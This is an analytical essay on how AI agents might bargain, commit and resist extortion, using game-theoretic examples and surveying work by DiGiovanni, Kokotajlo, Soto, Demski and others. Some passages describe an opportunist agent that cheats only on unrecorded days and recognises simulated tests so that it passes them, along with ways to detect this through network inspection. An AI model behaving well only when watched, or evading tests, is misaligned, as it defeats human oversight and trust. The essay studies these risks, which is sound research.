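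Accuracy at this level could be enough to make honesty the better strategy. Suppose Alice reads Bob's program correctly with probability a and holds back only if she thinks he will. In the reservoir game, Bob then gets 3a on average from a program that holds back and 4 − 3a from one that doesn't, so honesty is better for him when a exceeds two-thirds. At 88 per cent, he averages 2.64 from honesty and 1.36 from cheating. But the calculation assumes that Alice is equally likely to misread honest and dishonest programs. Nobody wrote the benchmark programs to fool a language model, but Bob could try many versions of his and submit one that she misreads.

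Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies had instructions to deceive. Their programs feinted and tried to exploit opponents more often, but did not do much better than those opponents. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first round. After that, the models adapted to how the opponent had played. In a simulation where better-scoring types of agent spread, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over.

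Agents could also publish their strategies in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) took this approach partly because of a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing the code went so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. In Glass's game, a language model reads both players' strategies, and then one player either shares a sum equally or takes it all. Of nine strategies, sharing with exactly those who would share in return did best, and always taking everything came last.

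When two players both follow that winning strategy, sharing and taking are equally consistent with their written strategies. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the model rather than the strategies. Two other models agreed with the judge's decisions in 79 and 78 of 81 cases. The experiment shows that language models can interpret a written policy consistently, but it doesn't test whether a player would keep to one, because the judge carried out every strategy as written.

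### Can Alice read Bob's policy from his conduct?

Bob is more likely to be a neural network than a short program, and Alice may have only a record of what he has done. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand commitments encoded in each other's networks unless their developers coordinate. This looks like a translation problem, so natural latents might help. Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to policies, so the argument here extends their work.

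Let X₁ and X₂ be logs of Bob's conduct over two separate 100-day periods, and let the latent be his policy, meaning what he would do in each situation. If the policy is fixed and the periods have nothing else in common, the policy mediates between the logs. If Bob learns from experience or holds grudges, the policy has to include his memory, which changes over time.

Redundancy depends on which part of the policy Alice wants to know. "Bob keeps the water below 21 °C on ordinary days" is easy to recover from either log. But suppose that on one day in 1,000, overheating the reservoir would earn Bob an exceptional profit. Alice considers it equally likely that Bob is faithful and would hold back even then, or that he is an opportunist and would not. Even if she can recognise such days afterwards, a log of 100 days has only a 9.5 per cent chance of including one. Reading it leaves, on average,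 0.905 of her original 1 bit of uncertainty, so this part of the policy is far from redundant. The two logs share only about 0.009 bits about it, so a constant latent, which carries no information about this part of the policy, would be natural to within 0.009 bits.

Bob may also know what he would do on an exceptional day, while Alice gives even odds. The theorem requires matching predictions, so it doesn't apply to Bob and Alice. It could apply to Alice and an arbitrator who had seen the same evidence about Bob.

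Longer logs would solve the problem of rare days, since 5,000 days would almost certainly include one. They would not help against an opportunist that breaks its promise only when nobody is recording. Its logs look the same as a faithful agent's, so Alice's odds stay even however many she reads. Bob has an incentive to behave this way, because his good conduct on recorded days persuades her to trust him on the others.

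Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for programs that receive only partial information about each other. They call a deviation undetectable if a player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. If both players can always deviate undetectably and neither owner randomises, the only stable outcomes of the program game are those of the original game. Alice and Bob would go back to running at full load. But in the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

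Alice could try to create the rare cases herself by testing Bob in a simulated reservoir where he would gain by cheating. An opportunist that recognises each test with probability 0.9, and cheats whenever it doesn't, would pass 20 independent tests only 12 per cent of the time, but one that always recognises them would pass every time. The simulation-based programs avoid this problem. Cooper and colleagues arrange the random numbers so that a simulated program can't tell it is in a simulation. It would be much harder to hide a simulation from an agent that normally watches a real reservoir through thousands of sensors.

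Shared concepts could be more useful if Bob let Alice inspect his network. An opportunist has to distinguish recorded days from unrecorded ones. If each of two separate sets of his observations is enough to reveal whether anyone is recording, that fact is redundant, and any latent of his that mediates between the two sets must determine it. Alice would then have a reason to expect the concept somewhere in his network, though she would still have to find it. An honest Bob might also keep track of when the sensors are on, so she would have to trace how the concept affects his decisions to tell whether he is honest or an opportunist.

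## Can agents that understand each other still lock in incompatible demands?

Suppose Alice and Bob can each bind themselves to a course of action and prove it to the other. This lets them keep deals, but it also lets each try to dictate the terms. If one can't back down from a demand, the other must either give way or get nothing.

### Why agents race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care whether the options they face result from someone's past aggression. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they think the victim might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be worse. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

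An agent commits "first" if it doesn't yet know of the other's commitment when it makes its own, even if the other committed earlier by the clock. Suppose Bob predicts Alice's decision over the weekend, adjusts to it, and binds himself on Monday. If Alice then binds herself on Tuesday knowing nothing of his decision, she is still first.

Each agent thus has a reason to commit before it has learned much, which can harm both. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

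The same could happen at the reservoir. Bob asks for 8, his share under Nash's rule, but Alice counts anything above 5.71 as bullying. She asks for 7.14, and Bob counts anything above 6 as bullying. Each considers its own demand fair but has committed to punishing the other's. Because these commitments are already in place, a perfect translation of "bullying" would show them why they are fighting but would not stop the fight.

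Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee this in time to choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they are wise enough. They would all gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. He doubts that we can take much comfort from costly fights being fairly rare among people, because an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by editing its code and could prove it more easily than a person could, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain that they are.

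### A clash without a misunderstanding

Kokotajlo's two AIs disagreed about what was fair, but agents can clash without disagreeing about fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pie of 100 units. Each knows the rules and what every share is worth to the other. Each can either commit to demanding 60 without looking at what the other has done, or look before deciding. If both commit without looking, their demands are incompatible and both get 0. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. Suppose also that an agent that looks first always gets 40, because the other notices and demands 60.

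Let p be the probability Alice assigns to Bob committing blind. She gets 60(1 − p) on average from committing blind and 40 from looking first, so committing is better if p is below one third. If she puts p at 20 per cent, she expects 48 from committing. If Bob makes the same estimate about her, he commits too, and both get nothing.

Assuming that two agents that both look first would split the pie equally makes looking more attractive, but the problem remains. Looking would then be worth 50 − 10p, and committing blind would be better only if p were below a new threshold of 20 per cent. Two agents that each put p at 10 per cent would still both commit and get nothing.

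Each agent chose sensibly given its beliefs, but both had badly underestimated the chance of a clash. Accurate beliefs would make clashes rarer without ruling them out. In the original version, if each agent commits blind one third of the time and knows the other does the same, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and they clash one time in nine.

Language models can also get stuck on incompatible demands. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two models bargained on behalf of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. In one sample negotiation, both gradually lowered their claims until they agreed. In another, each kept defending its side's position for five rounds, and their claims never became compatible. Two samples can't show how common such deadlocks are. But neither model had to bind itself for this one to happen, so something other than commitment can also keep demands incompatible.

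### How attempts to avoid a clash can fail

DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining includes a phase before the agents exchange demands, and much of the danger arises there. An agent can commit to limits on the program that will bargain for it, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments. It can also take time to think or develop new abilities. The phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has settled on. These programs can contain conditions, so an agent has options besides making a rigid demand or giving in to whoever commits first.

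An agent might close its channel to protect itself. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She tries to show him that it can't by refusing to look, but there is a danger that Bob is doing the same.

Even agents with these abilities may make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* examines three ways Bob might try to ensure that the demands are compatible, and explains how each can fail.

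Bob could look up Alice's program on a server they both trust before he chooses his own. But Alice could add a clause that raises her demand if he has looked, reasoning that he probably means to adapt to what he finds and is therefore likely to accept a worse deal. If her program can't detect whether he looked, she could watch the server herself and commit to a high demand as soon as he uses it. Bob then faces the same choice as in the pie example, between a safe but poor deal and a gamble.

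He could instead choose his program without looking at Alice's and have it adjust his demand. It would start with an ambitious demand, check whether it was compatible with her program's demand, and lower it if not. Alice could exploit this as well, by including a clause in her program that demands more from any program that backs down.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which programs that can read each other still fail to agree. Two AI assistants must agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Suppose each side expects the other's program to insist on its own favourite slot unless it meets a program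 that never yields. Each side's best reply is then a program that never yields, so both submit one and no meeting takes place.

Bob might also hope that Alice follows the same decision procedure as he does. She would then make the same choice as him, so demanding 60 would lead to a clash. DiGiovanni objects that two agents with the same decision theory can still follow different procedures, because they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. In the pie example, an agent that put p at 20 per cent should commit, while one with the same theory that put p at 40 per cent should look first.

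DiGiovanni claims that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, but he rejects the view that clashes are inevitable. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023), he expected aggressive demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he thought some AIs might have preferences or beliefs so extreme that they would consider the risk of conflict worth taking.

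### Why the agents may not reach an equilibrium

Much of game theory would exclude the case in which both agents estimate 20 per cent and both commit. Agents that act on their beliefs about each other will generally reach a Nash equilibrium only if those beliefs are accurate. DiGiovanni considers accurate beliefs too strong an assumption for AI bargaining. The agents can choose from a vast range of conditional programs, and an agent may have an incentive not to find out which one the other has chosen, because knowing can leave it with a worse deal. He knows of no standard argument for equilibrium that accounts for this incentive.

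Some economists have argued that rational players learn to predict one another from experience. DiGiovanni replies that Bob's record may not be enough for Alice to predict what he will do this time. His past choices depended on what he then believed about other agents, and he has presumably changed his mind about some of them since. The stakes may also have been lower, or someone may have been enforcing rules. Alice would have to decide how closely the old cases resemble the new one, and she can't learn that from the record.

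He also does not think that rational agents could always predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. He finds it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster are similar enough for this to work. Against the claim that equilibrium describes real behaviour, he points out that people routinely depart from it in much simpler games.

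DiGiovanni instead asks what each agent would plausibly believe about the other and what it would then choose. This approach can explain a clash that equilibrium theory would rule out, but it makes few firm predictions without an account of where the beliefs come from. In the pie example, the outcome depends on whether each agent puts p above or below one third, and the rules of the game don't determine that.

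### Would capable agents let the first mover win?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Under his rule for unfair offers, if Alice thinks 50 is fair, she would refuse 40 just over one time in six, so Bob would gain nothing by demanding 60. Committing earlier wouldn't help Bob, because the rule ignores when he committed. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably avoid the trap. But an agent that followed this rule would not be responding only to consequences in Kokotajlo's sense, and he wasn't confident that developers would build AIs to follow it.

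DiGiovanni argues that the rule solves the problem only if almost every agent adopts it, or if the rest adapt to those that do. Alice doesn't adapt her policy to Bob's because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and Bob may reason the same way. If he believes most agents would accept 40, he commits to demanding 60. When he then meets an agent like Alice, both sometimes get nothing.

Alice can't make Bob expect her refusals if he has chosen not to look. Yudkowsky later agreed that this was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve.

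A similar difficulty affects his idea that parties with different notions of fairness could settle on a deal somewhat worse for both. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, facing an aligned one, Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to use this procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a costly conflict and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but to make the promise credible, it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused, which is harder than proving what it will do.

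*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it doesn't examine the other's commitment first. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) An agent can use the time to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's, and to make sure that a small overlap between the demands does little harm.

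In the essay's example, two agents each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Without the extra penalty, an agent could claim 70 per cent at no risk, since it would still keep 49 per cent if the other agent claimed more than it had hoped.

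If Alice and Bob both demanded 60 under this rule, each would end up with 20 instead of nothing. But this would also weaken the deterrent against committing blind, which would now be worthwhile if p were below one half, rather than one third. The rule could therefore make each clash less harmful but clashes more common.

Within a week, the essay's author had noticed a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Alice adds an exception to her policy and gives way to any agent that committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. She does better against such agents, and the exception doesn't encourage them, because they didn't know about it. But if agents like Alice reason this way, committing in ignorance wins after all. The author had also begun to doubt that an agent could think carefully about its demand without imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. The penalty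 rule might still stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

### Delays and second chances

A platform that records agents' commitments could give them time to notice a clash. Suppose every commitment stays tentative for one minute. Alice commits to demanding 60, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. During the next minute, each sends the platform a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's, so Bob can choose to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment, in which case she gets 60 and he gets 40. The decisions must be sealed, or each agent would race to be the first to announce that it was keeping its commitment.

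Alice still gains 20 by committing a second earlier, so the agents have as much reason to hurry as before, though a tie no longer has to ruin them. Bob could also refuse to withdraw and hope that Alice does instead. The platform orders commitments by clock time, but the races Kokotajlo describes depend on what each agent has learned. The delay also has no effect if Bob has already committed elsewhere. The scheme would therefore work only if nearly all agents found it easier or more convincing to commit on the platform than off it.

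DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a remedy for programs that can read each other. Each side wraps its original program in a second one that can renegotiate. If the original programs would clash, the wrappers check whether both have named the same better outcome for that case. If so, the wrappers carry it out, and otherwise the original programs run. In the meeting example, both wrappers could replace any clash with the third slot, which gives each side 1 instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement, because neither side can end up worse off than under the original programs, whatever those were.

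A program that simply backs down gives the other side a reason to demand more. A renegotiating program avoids this weakness. DiGiovanni explains that it changes its behaviour only if the other side would have made the same demands against the original program, which doesn't renegotiate. If Alice demands more because Bob is willing to renegotiate, Bob's program won't renegotiate with her.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, each side can secure at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it. A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The result requires that neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, along with a few similar conditions.

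The value of this guarantee depends on which deals are available. If the only efficient divisions of the pie are 60–40 and 40–60, each agent is guaranteed at least 40. If the agents can divide the pie anywhere, each agent's worst efficient division gives it nothing, so the guarantee is empty. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because agents with conflicting interests may fail to improve on this minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

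### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

Alice's estimate of p might change if she considered how similar Bob is to her. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two copies of it play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice it does, so both cooperate.

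These agents favour simple explanations, so they expect others to be somewhat similar to themselves. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. Meulemans and colleagues mention AIs built on the same base model as a practical case.

In the pie example, even a modest chance that Bob will decide exactly as she does would be enough to change Alice's mind. Suppose she puts that chance at q, and thinks that otherwise he commits blind 20 per cent of the time. If she commits blind, the chance that he has done so too is q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one third when q is one sixth. If q is any higher, she does better to look first.

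But Bob could benefit from reasoning differently from Alice. If she holds back because she thinks he reasons as she does, he can safely demand 60. In a discussion of his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni pointed out that an agent that can decide independently of its counterpart has an incentive to do so if it is confident that the counterpart will give in.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents learn to predict each other accurately, as long as each gave the truth some probability at the start. This condition is hard to meet, because each agent's policy depends on which policies it considers possible for the other. If Alice starts to consider Bob's policy possible, her own best policy may change to one that Bob hasn't considered. If Bob then considers it, his policy may change too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that avoid this problem by considering every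 world that a computer could simulate, including worlds that contain agents like themselves.

This seems to weaken DiGiovanni's case against assuming accurate beliefs, but the proof concerns a long series of interactions. Agents in a commitment race have a reason to bind themselves before the first interaction, when neither has any evidence to learn from. Similarity could still help them then, since it affects what they expect before seeing any evidence, but the outcome would depend on how similar they think they are.

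### Agreeing about the water but not about each other

Alice and Bob may make the same predictions about the reservoir, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires, but not about each other's programs. Bob knows that he has committed to demanding 60, while Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he has, so the theorem doesn't cover his commitments. A shared concept wouldn't solve her problem anyway, because she already understands what "Bob has committed to 60" means but doesn't know whether it is true.

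When two agents disagree about the water, they can take more measurements until their forecasts match. Here, both have a reason not to resolve the disagreement. Alice expects 48 if she commits without looking and 40 if she looks first, so finding out whether Bob has committed lowers her expected payoff by 8. Bob is in the same position. If Alice could look without his knowing, she would take 60 when he hadn't committed and 40 when he had, for an average of 56. Looking hurts her only because Bob can find out that she did it, or predict that she will.

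Shared concepts might be more useful for renegotiation, though neither Wentworth and Lorell nor DiGiovanni and colleagues make this connection. Two wrappers can resolve a failed negotiation only if they specify the same outcome. Suppose Alice's specifies a ceiling of 21 °C for the reservoir's surface temperature and Bob's specifies 21 °C for its average temperature. In spring, when the water is well mixed, either would do, but the wrappers don't match and the original programs still conflict. If both agents had used a concept that was natural over the two banks, their wrappers would have been more likely to match. The agents would have to agree on the wording before binding themselves, but they could do so without revealing their intended demands.

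## Does acting on a policy chosen in advance remove the conflict?

In the pie example, Alice does worse if she looks at Bob's choice first, because Bob can take advantage of an agent that gives way to what it sees. She might do better to decide in advance how to respond to anything she could see, and then stick to that plan. An updateless agent does this without a binding contract or device. After it receives new information, it still acts on the policy that looked best beforehand. People who discuss bargaining between superintelligent AIs sometimes say conflict won't be a problem because such AIs will be updateless.

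### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks Alice for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Alice first hears about the game after the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

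Alice gains nothing by paying now. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on tails was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If someone had told her about the game in time, she would have signed a contract that forced her to pay. No one did, so an agent that updates on the result keeps its $100. Omega can predict this, so such an agent would have got nothing on heads either. An updateless agent pays.

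For a single agent, updatelessness removes the conflict between what the agent would have wanted to promise and what it later wants to do. This works even if the agent never had a chance to promise anything, because it only has to ask which policy it would have chosen in advance.

The answer depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before the information arrived. One reader of Nesov's essay imagined an opposite being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If Alice's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega was p, a policy of paying was worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing $10,000p. Paying was therefore better only if p was below about one third.

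Updatelessness can also protect an agent from bullies. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which Bob moves first and can predict exactly how Alice will respond. Alice loses 1 if she swerves while Bob goes straight, 10 if they crash, and nothing if Bob swerves and she goes straight. If she decides after seeing his move, she will swerve when he goes straight, so he goes straight. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he predicts this and swerves.

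### Every fact can be used or ignored

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems between agents. Letting its actions depend on a piece of information helps an agent avoid mistakes. But if Alice's action depends on what Bob does, Bob can use that to steer her. If she ignores what he does, she keeps her influence over him but may keep acting on a mistake.

Alice's policy in Chicken could be such a mistake. Suppose Bob has some chance p of being a reckless driver who goes straight whatever her policy is. She loses 10p on average by going straight and 1 by swerving, so her policy is better only if p is below 10 per cent. She would like to find out which kind of driver he is. But if she swerves whenever he looks reckless, an ordinary Bob will go straight too.

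Soto argues that if she learned everything and then decided which facts to use, Bob could still exploit that decision because it would depend on all the facts. If it didn't depend on them, she would be ignoring them.

When both agents are updateless, the conflict remains, but it now arises from their priors. In the pie example, two agents who each start out assigning only a 20 per cent chance to the other committing blind will both choose a policy of demanding 60. An agent that updated, and had not bound itself, would back down on seeing the other's demand and still get 40. These two see the clash coming but keep to their policies and get nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so the incentive to commit early becomes an incentive to stop updating early.

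Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the difficulty is deciding beforehand which actions should depend on which facts. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

Another reader suggested that updateless agents should use a shared rule for resolving conflicts of interest to choose a joint policy, which is a plan for both of them. In the reservoir's version of Chicken, the plan could be for both agents to hold back, which gives each 3. If Bob insisted on full load, Alice could treat this like an unfair offer under Yudkowsky's rule and respond with full load slightly more than a quarter of the time.

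The reader acknowledged that this works only if the agents' ideas of a good outcome are compatible. Soto added that Bob might punish any idea of fairness too far from his own, and that whether Alice should risk this depends again on her prior.

Soto also does not expect intelligence alone to solve the problem. An AI that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. Competition might not favour updateless agents, because they stake a lot on their priors being right. But agents that always update may lose resources to others that exploit them.

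### How much should an agent pretend not to know?

An updateless agent also has to decide which earlier state of knowledge to reason from. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) illustrates this with two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and, because it is odd, has given the paperclip AI control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple AI would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

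The staple AI now asks for control, arguing that before either AI knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap universes, because the swap would have given each an even chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wanted instead of 10¹⁰. This resembles counterfactual mugging, except that the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. Dai asks whether, if the paperclip AI should honour a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit, it should also honour one it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

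One participant in the discussion proposed that agents should set aside only information they don't both have. Both AIs know the digit, so under this rule the paperclip AI would keep its universe. The participant then noticed that learning the digit had made the larger prize unattainable, whatever the digit was, and was left unsure which decision was right.

A reader of Soto's essay preferred a simpler rule, under which an agent ignores observations, such as a coin toss, but uses the results of any calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that other agents might not follow the same rule and could gain by committing before thinking things through. The reader accepted that the agent would sometimes lose out.

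### Correcting a prior that left something out

An agent that fixes its policy early may not have thought of every possibility. In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice plans to go straight because it never occurred to her that Bob might be reckless. She then sees him go straight, which she had thought he would never do, and realises that he might be. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with had it known of this possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides she should have considered the two kinds of driver equally likely, she swerves, because she loses 5 on average by going straight and only 1 by swerving.

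An ordinary Bob can exploit this by going straight on purpose to make her think of reckless drivers. Macé and colleagues show that no version of open-minded updatelessness can both always resist this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that the revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised prior, because they think being sometimes exploitable is better than ignoring a possibility the agent now takes seriously.

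This is different from learning that Bob has committed to something, because Alice changes her prior only to include possibilities she had missed. Supporters say others therefore have a reason to tell her only about things she would have wanted to consider anyway. Soto thinks the trade-off between learning and influence remains, and that open-mindedness mainly helps identify which limited commitments look safe given current knowledge. Macé and colleagues also leave open how an agent should choose its initial prior.

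*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason for an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) to revise its prior. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. The calculation never changes, so a strictly updateless agent pays forever. Its prior might also include far-fetched worlds. If it gave even odds to ending up in a world where lizards richly reward agents that update, it would refuse to pay Omega for the sake of that reward, even on Earth, where the lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior is likely to include something like these lizards.

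As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent update on each fact after a delay. The agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. A critic could object that, judged by its own prior, the agent would do better never to update. Demski replies that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse, and that an AI built to serve them should be able to learn this too.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski treats the problem as bargaining inside a single agent. Suppose an AI's designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that humans care as much about getting what they value in the other possible universe as in their own. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, while making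 whatever humans turn out to want has an expected value of 95. A strictly updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after discovering that humans wanted puppies.

Demski instead treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. The disagreement point is what an agent that updates would do, and the AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that point (the Nash solution). In this example, no policy improves on the disagreement point under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI makes what humans actually want. But if two hypotheses are exact opposites, no policy can benefit both, so the product of gains is always zero and the AI has no reason to choose a policy that would benefit all the others. Demski chose the Nash solution mostly out of habit, and an agent that used another rule could reach a different policy from the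 same evidence. Alice and Bob may therefore still make incompatible demands, even if each bargains inside their own prior.

### Contracts that agents follow before they know the result

Agents might coordinate without predicting each other in detail if both follow the same small program. In forum discussions of updatelessness, Vladimir Nesov calls such a program a contract. Each agent lets the contract control part of its conduct before knowing what the contract will output. Because both agents run the same program and follow its output, their actions are coordinated. The output doesn't depend on why an agent runs the program, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever adds the numbers. Nesov regards laws, social norms and moral principles as contracts, and commitment races as failures to establish them.

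At the reservoir, the contract could be a program that takes the sensor logs and both agents' costs and outputs a temperature ceiling. Alice would agree to follow the ceiling whether it was 19 or 23 °C. She and Bob would need to understand the program, which might be far simpler than either of them. If she waited to see the ceiling before deciding whether to follow it, Bob would have no reason to rely on her.

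The agents still have to pick the same contract. If they can talk, they can write one down. Nesov suggests that agents with no contact might find common contracts in their priors, much as neural networks trained on the same data may find the same internal structures. This is speculative and seems to require priors that are already similar.

Agents that can talk may still prefer different contracts, but choosing early can reduce the disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between a program that applies Nash's rule, which gave (6, 8) in the earlier example, and one that applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gave about (7.14, 5.71). If there is an even chance that their positions will be reversed, so that each gets the other's figure, the Nash program is worth 7 to each of them and the Kalai-Smorodinsky program about 6.43. Both then choose the Nash program. But once they believe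 that the original positions are more than two-thirds likely, Alice prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky program while Bob still prefers the Nash program.

Soto doubted that contracts solve the general problem, though he thought they might help agents that were already fairly cooperative. Another participant asked how anyone could know that a large, complicated agent would really follow a contract when its partner did. Nesov answered that the contract should do this reasoning, by considering the whole class of agents that might follow it, and that the agents should simply follow it. This only moves Alice's problem to the contract, which would still need evidence about agents like Bob.

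### The same forecasts from different priors

Shared concepts could help Alice and Bob write a contract, but they don't ensure that both would have agreed to it in advance. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents' predictions about some observables have converged, but an updateless agent may act on beliefs it held before they converged. This argument does not come from the natural latents literature.

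Suppose a heat wave is about to hit one bank of the reservoir. The agent on the other bank could then cut its computing load to help, which would cost it 2 and gain the affected agent 6. No one enforces any agreement, but each agent can predict whether the other would help if their positions were reversed, and helps only an agent that would. If h is an agent's prior probability of being the one that needs help, a policy of helping is worth

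6h − 2(1 − h),

which is positive when h is above one quarter.

Alice's prior gave her a 10 per cent chance of being hit, so the policy was worth −1.2 to her. Bob's prior gave him a 50 per cent chance, so it was worth 2 to him. The heat wave hits Bob's bank. Both agents now have the same readings, make the same forecasts and can translate each other's terms perfectly. Bob asks for help and points out that he would have helped her. Alice refuses because the policy never looked worthwhile from her prior, though she would have helped if she had started at 50 per cent.

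More data would not remove this disagreement, because an updateless agent still acts on its prior. As evidence accumulates, agents with different priors often come to make nearly the same predictions, which makes the translation theorem useful but also makes their priors harder to infer from their forecasts. Bob can't reliably infer Alice's prior from her behaviour either. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of world model and goal, so Alice might refuse because her prior is low or because she places a high value on her computing work.

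A defender of shared contracts could reply that the agents need little prior agreement. In the discussion of Dai's problem, a participant pointed out that an agent facing counterfactual mugging has to ignore only one bit of knowledge, how the coin landed. The heat-wave example partly supports this reply. If Alice and Bob had each initially put their own chance of being hit at 30 per cent, each would have thought the other more likely to need help, but the policy would still have been worth 0.4 to both. Their priors don't have to match, as long as each puts their own chance of being hit above one quarter.

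But the agents must also agree on how much of their knowledge to set aside. Suppose Alice's estimate of 10 per cent came from a weather report, and before reading it she would have said 50 per cent. Bob wants her to reason from what she knew before the report, and she wants to use what she knew after it, even though both understand the report in the same way. Dai's question about the digits of pi raises the same problem. Once the heat wave has arrived, Alice and Bob each know which answer benefits them.

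Open-minded agents might come closer to removing the conflict. If Alice and Bob used the same principles for choosing priors and had thought of the same possibilities, their revised priors would match. Shared concepts could help them consider the same possibilities, because Bob could describe to Alice one she had overlooked. But he would have a reason to mention only the possibilities that made her more willing to give way, as when he drove straight to make her think of reckless drivers.

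## How can an agent resist extortion, and does a shared idea of a threat help?

Bob can also pressure Alice by threatening to harm her. Suppose he has a tank of hot waste water beside her intake and says he will empty it unless she gives him some computing time. The time is worth 3 to each of them. If he empties the tank, Alice would lose 10 in damaged hardware, and Bob would lose 1 and gain nothing.

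This is extortion because Bob is seeking a concession by threatening to harm Alice in a way he otherwise wouldn't. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes threats in much the same way. The definition depends on a baseline, which is what Bob would do if Alice could not respond. If her communications were down and he knew it, he would leave the tank closed.

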